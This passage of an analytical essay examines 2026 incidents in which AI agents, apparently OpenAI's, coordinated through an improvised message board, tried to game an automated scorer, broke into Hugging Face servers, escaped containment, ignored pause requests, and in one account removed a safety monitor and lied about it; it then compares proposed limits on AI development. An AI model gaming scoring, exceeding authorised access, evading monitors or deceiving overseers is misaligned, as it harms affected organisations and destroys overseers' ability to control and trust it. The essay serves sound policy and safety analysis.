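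Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they had read the published description of the test and wrongly believed that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort and gained them nothing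 on the test.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data.

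Many agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One stopped for that reason, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. A few refused to take part, but that did not stop the others. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents put a lot of work into deceiving the automated scorer but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) similarly thought the agent was cautiously mapping what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". The agents did a great deal of damage in pursuit of a test score, without any ambition to escape human control.

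### Nine days to find the culprit

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but did not know whose agent it was, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

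OpenAI's agents had meanwhile gained administrator access to part of the company's internal research systems. An alert on 19 July led to an investigation. On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind the main intrusion nine days after it took place on 11 July, and a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

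Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had several earlier chances. Agents had started leaving notes for one another during training in May, and late that month an internal team saw them doing this and accessing the internet, which was forbidden. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate and to reach the internet. The leaders who oversaw the July repair had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered.

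The June alarm counts especially against the view that the incident happened because people could not follow what the agents were doing. The staff on call had traced the activity correctly and could have stopped it. In Chan and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had the capacity for oversight but did not achieve it.

### What the two reports could establish

OpenAI's technical report attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept going for days, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. It also cites training, in which some agents had earned rewards by cheating or by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, making later agents more likely to do the same.

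The report's findings on safeguards are more encouraging. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, in which AI models read other models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software that customers use cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both findings are OpenAI's own, and the first may be too favorable because OpenAI had refined its monitoring for the investigation with hindsight. The hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when agents share what they find. If it applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and a single agent found the credentials that made the others' attacks possible.

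METR's report does not show whether OpenAI is right about this. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate about what the agents did and why. These did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or OpenAI's planned remedies. METR thought the safeguards against cyberattacks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not assess this. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR has called for independent investigations that also cover root causes, and The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

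The investigators' own difficulties are some of the best evidence about oversight in the affair. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, more than thirty working years. So the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading, at a cost of around $400,000 in computing credits. Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reviewing. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They also say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Because there was too much to read, people who could have judged any single passage had to trust an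 unreliable model to choose which passages they saw.

### More incidents, and an escape after the repairs

Developers other than OpenAI have had this problem too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April. METR's report also cites an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards.

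Some incidents happened outside security tests. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports OpenAI's September disclosure that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. At the Department of Education they found developer keys for government data, though they gathered only public information. In another case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, says that agents apparently from OpenAI also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. That number is alarming,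 but OpenAI was searching its past records for such activity, so the number is little evidence of whether incidents are becoming more frequent.

The escape on 20 September matters more for the argument because it came after two months of repairs. OpenAI had replaced live internet access in frontier training with a stored copy of the web. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), a model exploited a configuration error to get outside this "offline world". The model reached an external chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor caught the escape, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

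OpenAI then had its most cyber-capable models search the research environment for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found some in almost every service that still had limited internet access. OpenAI says the models found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors, but METR and Redwood Research identified several more vulnerabilities. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with no internet access. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. For research on the most advanced models, Control Room also blocks every request if it breaks down, so a fault in the shutdown system no longer leaves those models running.

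Monitoring has also failed. In October OpenAI disclosed that an agent running GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it, according to a third-hand account in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

### Negligence or capability

These events support two readings. On the negligence reading, companies ran powerful systems carelessly, with badly configured test environments, safeguards switched off and nobody responsible for following up alarms. (Negligence here means poor practice, whether or not it meets the legal definition.) On the capability reading, the systems have already outpaced their overseers, at least in computer security, and better practice will only postpone the next escape.

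If the negligence reading is right, most incidents should occur where known safeguards are missing, and incidents should become rarer or milder as companies adopt those safeguards. If the capability reading is right, agents should keep finding new ways around safeguards after each repair, and overseers should often learn of incidents late or from somebody else.

The July incident fits the negligence reading well. The monitors were not running on the test, and staff had at least three warnings. Hugging Face, which had no special knowledge of the models, detected 700 coordinated agents and shut them out within days. The September incident also supports this reading. By then a monitor was running and caught the escape, and the known harm was contact with one chatbot rather than a break-in at another company.

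But the repeated escapes support the capability interpretation. OpenAI's July repair worked for about a day after testing resumed. The agents also used weaknesses that nobody had known about, so installing every available security update would not have contained them. A model escaped again after two months in which OpenAI had made preventing another escape one of its main priorities. When OpenAI had AI agents look for weaknesses, the agents found them almost everywhere that human engineers had left a connection.

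Two escapes are too few to show a trend, and they involved different models and settings. The public record also includes only the incidents that somebody noticed. A defender of the capability reading can always suspect that the most skilful agents went undetected, so a year with few reported incidents is hard to interpret. It would be more useful to plant agents that try to escape under known conditions and count how many the monitors catch. OpenAI's search in September was partly such a test, but the company chose the conditions and reported the result itself.

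The two readings are also less opposed than they look, because what counts as adequate care depends on how capable the system is. Suppose that a test environment has k flaws and that an agent finds each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an environment has 20 flaws and an agent has a 1% chance of finding each, the agent gets out 18% of the time. A better model with a 20% chance of finding each flaw gets out 99% of the time. Engineers would have to remove 19 of the 20 flaws to bring the risk back to roughly its original level. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's technical report similarly warns that a group of agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. An engineer who leaves one behind has made an ordinary mistake, which would have had no consequences with a weaker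 model.

So the negligence reading is right that better practice can prevent many of these incidents, but the standard of practice has to rise with every model. Whether it can rise fast enough depends largely on using AI to find the flaws first. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says that tools built around its models have secured the company far beyond what its staff could have done unassisted. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the list of weaknesses the models found supports his claim and also shows how much the staff had missed on their own.

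None of this required systems that were generally superior to people. The agents in July misunderstood how OpenAI would score them and worked for days on a problem that did not exist. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Their advantages in speed, numbers, persistence and finding security weaknesses were enough to cause a temporary loss of control. But people regained control, so the incidents do not establish that oversight must fail against a much more capable system, or that a failure would be permanent.

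### Whether developers stop when control is in doubt

The oversight view relies on companies to hold back when they cannot supervise a system, and some incidents in 2026 tested whether they would. Before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, it had already paused internal access to a long-running model that took unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company added tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack.

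In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and said a significant number of workloads involving Astra would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. But at the end of the month Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

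OpenAI paused again after the September escape, this time stopping training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

No law required these expensive decisions, and President Trump said at the time that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The decisions are therefore good evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop on its own. If the report is accurate, the shelved release is the most encouraging case, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model had harmed any customer.

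The incidents are weaker evidence that companies will stop for long enough. The September pause lasted at most eleven days, and OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, between its two pauses. The main pauses followed incidents that were public or about to become public, when carrying on would have been embarrassing. Even shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been in OpenAI's commercial interest, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its authority. A harder test would be whether a company would pause a model that customers wanted and that only its own safety staff distrusted.

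Outsiders would struggle to learn of such a case. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

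OpenAI also decides for itself when to end a restriction. It plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not described those safeguards.

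## The limits on development that have been proposed

Most proposals for limiting AI development would let someone other than the developer decide when a restriction begins and ends. The mildest would require companies to publish their safety plans, and the strictest, a draft treaty, would have governments monitor every sizeable cluster of AI chips. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asks only for help in developing the tools to impose limits and does not propose any itself.

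### What the law requires now

The main laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to report what goes wrong. They don't limit how capable a system may become or how quickly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The larger developers of such models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Each company writes its own plan, and the law does not set a maximum level of risk. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies are also adding procedures for a 2026 Illinois measure, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing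 the Frontier Essay*, takes this as proof that a company can submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model on the European market, but this power would not stop a company from building a model and using it only in its own laboratory in California. Article 14 of the Act also requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to understand what those systems can and cannot do, though Bodkin and colleagues note that it is vague about how well they must understand this. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had put off the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027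 at the earliest.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

The US government can also act without any AI law. In June 2026 it shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by imposing export controls on them, as Zvi recounts in *AI #173*. The administration said that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Zvi replies that the alleged workaround was asking the model to fix insecure code, which any good programming model must be able to do. Either way, Anthropic apparently had no published threshold it could have used to predict such an order.

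### Commitments to stop at a threshold

Several AI companies have written their own policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues. The policies don't restrict what the company does below the threshold. The company itself runs the tests, decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

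Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi quotes a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the new policy abandons "unilateral commitments to slow or stop".

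The new condition matters because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, the policy will seldom require Anthropic to pause. The company did slow down voluntarily several times later in the year.

### Audits of what the builders understand

Thresholds of this kind apply to the model, but Bodkin and colleagues propose a test of the people who build it, called a comprehension audit. They found that human review was not keeping up with the growth in code, so they want evidence that somebody still understands the work before it goes ahead.

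Under one proposal, an independent auditor inside an AI company picks a piece of research, such as a change to the way a model is trained, either at random or because the records show little human review. The people responsible get short notice, so they can't cram, and then take something like a doctoral oral exam, lasting perhaps ninety minutes. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how they arrived at it. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

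The grades are a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, and a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team has caught up. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw what it has already released. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The company may not punish individuals for a poor result, because that would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

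A modest number of audits would reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, though rarer failures take many more audits to find.

This proposal directly addresses the volume gap, since a company could let its agents produce only as much as its staff can follow. It does not limit capability, and a team could pass every audit while building a model that is dangerous for reasons nobody understands. Bodkin and colleagues also admit that no one has tried the audits. Few organisations have the expertise to conduct them, and most of those depend on AI companies for access. The proposed remedy is for a regulator to require the audits and choose the auditor.

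### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June he called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress itself must slow down. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

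He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The September essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors have, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that the second step would need an antitrust waiver, and that the essay sets out four levels of agreement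 with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and left the other two to governments and the rest of the industry.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies at or near the frontier would have to admit embedded evaluators, submit to testing by the government or a licensed third party, and assess the risks whenever they started to train a new model or use it internally. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would also stop models that reached certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security. Amodei still rejects a general pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026)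 reports that he wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further.

The newest element is a waiting period. A company that had finished a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. A company that finished such a model on 1 January could sell it that day if it passed its safety tests, but the company's researchers would have to use older models to help develop the next one until March or April.

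Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, explains that work on safety and security is exempt, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait may get longer. The company also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, though no incident had forced it to.

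*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what these measures would achieve, using a forecasting model built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. The median results were as follows.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
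| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Both may be right, since a company can lose its lead in six weeks even if the world gains little extra time. Lifland's figures are all very uncertain, and for the longer wait he makes the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A law that covered only "significantly" better models would encourage companies to advance in steps too small to count.

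The safety exemption is another way around the rule. If the new model writes faster training code for a safety experiment, the company can use that code for everything else. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter techtrenches.dev, objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. It also objects that outsiders cannot see whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days or when it had really meant to start training. Embedded evaluators are the obvious answer, but their access is still incomplete. Zvi says this is partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

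### Quotas for computing power

The AI Futures Project wants tighter limits. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to the employees' statement in *How to pace the US frontier*, proposing four measures that the US government could impose on domestic companies. They think the government could start almost immediately.

One proposal would set quotas for how AI companies use their computing power. A company might have to spend at least 70% of it on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors inside the company would check how it used its computing power. Because they probably could not always tell safety research from capability research, the company would have to publish almost all the code and results from the safety share. It could still pass off capability research as safety research,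 but its rivals would get the benefit. The government would measure the capabilities of the newest models and adjust the quotas if progress was too fast or too slow.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that companies could game them fairly easily. For example, a company might sell computing power to a friendly start-up that does the company's research, and count the sale as serving a customer.

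As an alternative to quotas, Lifland and colleagues suggest a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. Companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Besides slowing research, this would delay the point when an AI system could sabotage the work or pass its own aims to its successor.

The group also proposes a temporary pause until the quotas or the delay is ready. The pause would be simple to enforce because a company required to use all its computing power to serve customers would have none left for training.

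In the long run, Lifland and his colleagues would ideally like a ceiling on risk, with independent assessors estimating the risk. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month. This would still add up to about 11% over a year, which shows how much risk they think companies may already be taking. A ceiling would reward a company for choosing a safer but slower method, which no quota does. However, assessors would have to agree on a number that nobody knows how to calculate, and the group now says that a ceiling is not the right way to start.

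### Bans on a kind of system

Other proposals would forbid certain systems. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. The Statement sets conditions for lifting the ban, but it names no regulator and gives no test for which systems the ban covers. Nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. Taken literally, the Statement would allow today's work to continue, including the automation of AI research that might lead to superintelligence.

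Aguirre, who heads the institute, would stop development earlier. He would ban autonomous general systems that could do most human jobs, even if they were not superhuman at any of them, but allow tools such as a very capable medical adviser that could not act by itself. Governments would enforce the ban by capping the computing power used to train and run models. The line between tools and banned systems is hard to draw because autonomy, generality and intelligence all come in degrees. A coding agent that works for an hour is less autonomous than one that works for a week, but they may be the same model with different settings.

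Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and halt advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### A treaty on training

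The most detailed of the strict proposals is a draft international agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The agreement would forbid companies to train new models with as much computation as those they already sell.

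*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) summarises how a limit on AI training would work. States would track new AI chips from the factory and move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored data centres. Devices on the hardware would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. States would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or lets people train a large model across many small sites, since either could let developers get around the limit. Each state would have the right to verify what the others were doing. People could still use existing AI models and train small ones.

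The New Indian Express doubts that anyone could verify limits on AI progress. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, which Amodei takes as his model for an international speed limit, capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one running an existing model. This objection is strong against an agreement that relies on watching from a distance, but weaker against the treaty, which would put monitors inside the data centres. Barnett accepts that states might deceive the monitors, or suspect one another of doing so. They could then switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it, but they would also lose the use of existing AI.

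### Where to draw the line

All the limits that go beyond disclosure need a threshold, which regulators could define by the computing power used to train a model or by what the model can do.

Computing power is easy to measure. A common approximation for today's language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above California's threshold. A regulator can check the total from the number of chips and how long they ran, without understanding the model.

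But computing power is only an indirect sign of danger. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations today, a thousand times the treaty's limit. The limit would keep such a model out of reach for a little over six years at the lower rate, or about 20 months at the higher rate. This is why the treaty restricts research too. A limit on training also doesn't count the computation models use when they reason for longer in use, which can make them more capable.

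Tests of capability get at the danger more directly, but METR's trouble in measuring time horizons shows how hard they are to do well. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could also train its model to do badly on the test. In November OpenAI proposed a different measure, as Zvi reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average ln p)

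Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so better models have lower perplexity. Companies calculate perplexity anyway, and it changes smoothly from one model to the next. But it may not reflect the later stages of training, where models learn much of what makes them useful agents, and nobody has shown at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous.

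A precise limit can also miss the risk it is meant to prevent. Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers in 2026, and 14 ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. Bodkin and colleagues quote a participant who thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion. For example, the International Dialogues on AI Safety stated in 2024 that no AI should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". A company could comply by having an employee approve changes without reading them. A rule against losing meaningful control would be closer to what people fear, but a company and its regulator could argue for months about whether it applied. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak thinks that humans can stay in control only if someone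 caps the rate of progress, but he does not know a good way to set the cap.

Imprecise limits can still be useful. Speed limits don't track danger exactly, since 50 kilometres an hour is safe on one street and reckless on another. But a driver who goes slightly too fast rarely does irreversible harm, and the authorities can change the limit after a few accidents. A regulator who expects no such warning from AI has to set the limit well below the level that seems dangerous, which forbids a lot of harmless work. Lifland and colleagues recommend quotas on computing power, adjusted regularly based on measured capability, which at least lets each measure correct the other.

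### How long governments will be able to act

Leicht expects American politicians to try to slow AI down before long, and to use blunt methods such as closing one or two laboratories if nobody has prepared better ones. If they wait too long, they may no longer be able to slow it down. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and assesses how easily they could recover. It gives no date for a point of no return, because researchers understand AI development too poorly to recognise one in advance.

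Control is easier now because a small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. If chips spread to hidden sites, or to countries that refuse inspection, governments would struggle to bring them back under supervision. Barnett classes six of the 15 developments as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The reversible ones include states refusing inspections, since governments can change their minds.

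The other five are almost impossible to undo. They include more efficient training methods, which nobody can unlearn, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that had deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy, so inspectors would have to watch every small cluster able to run one. Models that can automate AI research would cause a similar problem even if they did no direct harm, because restrictions on human researchers would no longer hold back progress.

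MIRI has long argued for stopping the development of superintelligence, and someone who thinks the danger is remote will not give Barnett's advice to act early the same weight. But much of his argument does not depend on wanting a halt. He points out that a government needs largely the same equipment to slow or steer AI as to stop it, because all three require knowing where the chips are and what they are being used for. Milder proposals need less of this equipment, since an auditor can question a team or check which model it is using without an inventory of the world's chips. These proposals apply only to companies that a government can already reach.

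### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | How outsiders check | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and EU laws (in force, or from January 2027 in New York) | Mainly training computation | Company writes the plan; regulators enforce it | Published plans, incident reports | All development; the EU can restrict sales |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Signing it | Company | Outside auditor | All development |
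| Company thresholds (voluntary) | A dangerous ability in the company's tests | Company | Published risk reports | Everything below the threshold |
| Comprehension audits (proposed) | Staff cannot explain their work | Independent auditor, with appeal | Oral examination, records | Any work that staff can explain |
| Amodei's waiting period (proposed; 14-day version voluntary) | A significantly more capable model | Government agency | Embedded evaluators | Training, approved releases, safety research |
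| AI Futures' quotas or nine-month delay (proposed) | Being a frontier company | US government | Auditors, published safety research | Service to customers, slower capability research |
| Statement on Superintelligence (a call) | Work towards superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | All other AI |
| Aguirre's line (proposed) | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Governments | Tracking of computing power | Systems that lack at least one of the three |
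| Sanders–Casar bill (introduced) | Advanced AI development; superintelligence | Congress | Left to later federal rules | Advanced work once rules exist, but never superintelligence |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty (draft) | Training above 10²⁴ operations | Member states | Monitored chips, inspections | Existing models, small training runs |

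## Whether the gap justifies special limits

A capability gap alone does not justify special limits. Chess engines are far better than any human player, yet nobody campaigns to restrict their development, because losing to one does no harm.

A special limit is a restriction on building or improving AI that goes beyond the safety and liability rules for ordinary products. To argue from the capability gap to such a limit, its defenders need four more premises: nobody can show that oversight is adequate, a failure would be grave and irreversible, the limit would reduce the risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks, and ordinary safety rules would not achieve the same reduction.

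Any of these premises can fail. A program that trades shares may be impossible for its owners to follow, but an exchange can halt trading, so most of its failures are recoverable. A program that reads X-rays could kill a patient by missing a tumour, but regulators can test it in the ordinary way, on scans that doctors have already diagnosed. The premises are most plausible for AI that does AI research. It produces more than the staff can read, it could pass a fault on to its successors, and it can do harm inside the laboratory, before any rule about selling products applies. The argument therefore supports limits on that kind of work much better than it supports limits on AI in general.

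There is no evidence that oversight works for AI systems far more capable than their overseers. This premise is easier to defend than the claim that oversight must fail. But there was also no evidence that the first aeroplane would be safe before it flew, so the premise alone does not justify special limits.

### Aircraft, reactors and AI models

Some industries already have to meet numerical safety standards before they operate. In the United States and Europe, authorities must certify an airliner's design before it enters service. Any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean less than about one in a billion per flight hour. For nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one serious core damage event per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The AI Futures Project gives a 1% existential risk per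 month as an example of a ceiling for AI. That is more than a thousand times the reactor benchmark, for a far worse outcome.

Nobody could prove a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by test flights alone. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in N, a tester needs about 3N trials without a failure, which here means three billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from parts they have tested. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

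This calculation needs parts with known failure rates and backups that fail independently. A language model has no such parts, its copies share its faults, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Even where the method applies, it can underestimate the risk. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, though all five reactors were old designs.

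Makers of aircraft, reactors and medicines all need permission before they release a product, so requiring the same of companies that make dangerous AI would not be extraordinary, despite the common complaint that it would be. Limits on development are more unusual. An aircraft maker can build a prototype and fly it on an experimental permit, and no authority controls how fast aircraft improve. A reactor, however, needs a licence before it starts up, because it can do harm whether or not anyone buys its electricity. AI models can also do harm without being sold. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and most of them ran on a model that was never on sale.

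Limits on the speed of research have few precedents. From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza and some coronaviruses more dangerous, but the pause affected a small field with little commercial value. A similar rule for frontier AI would restrict some of the richest companies in the world.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

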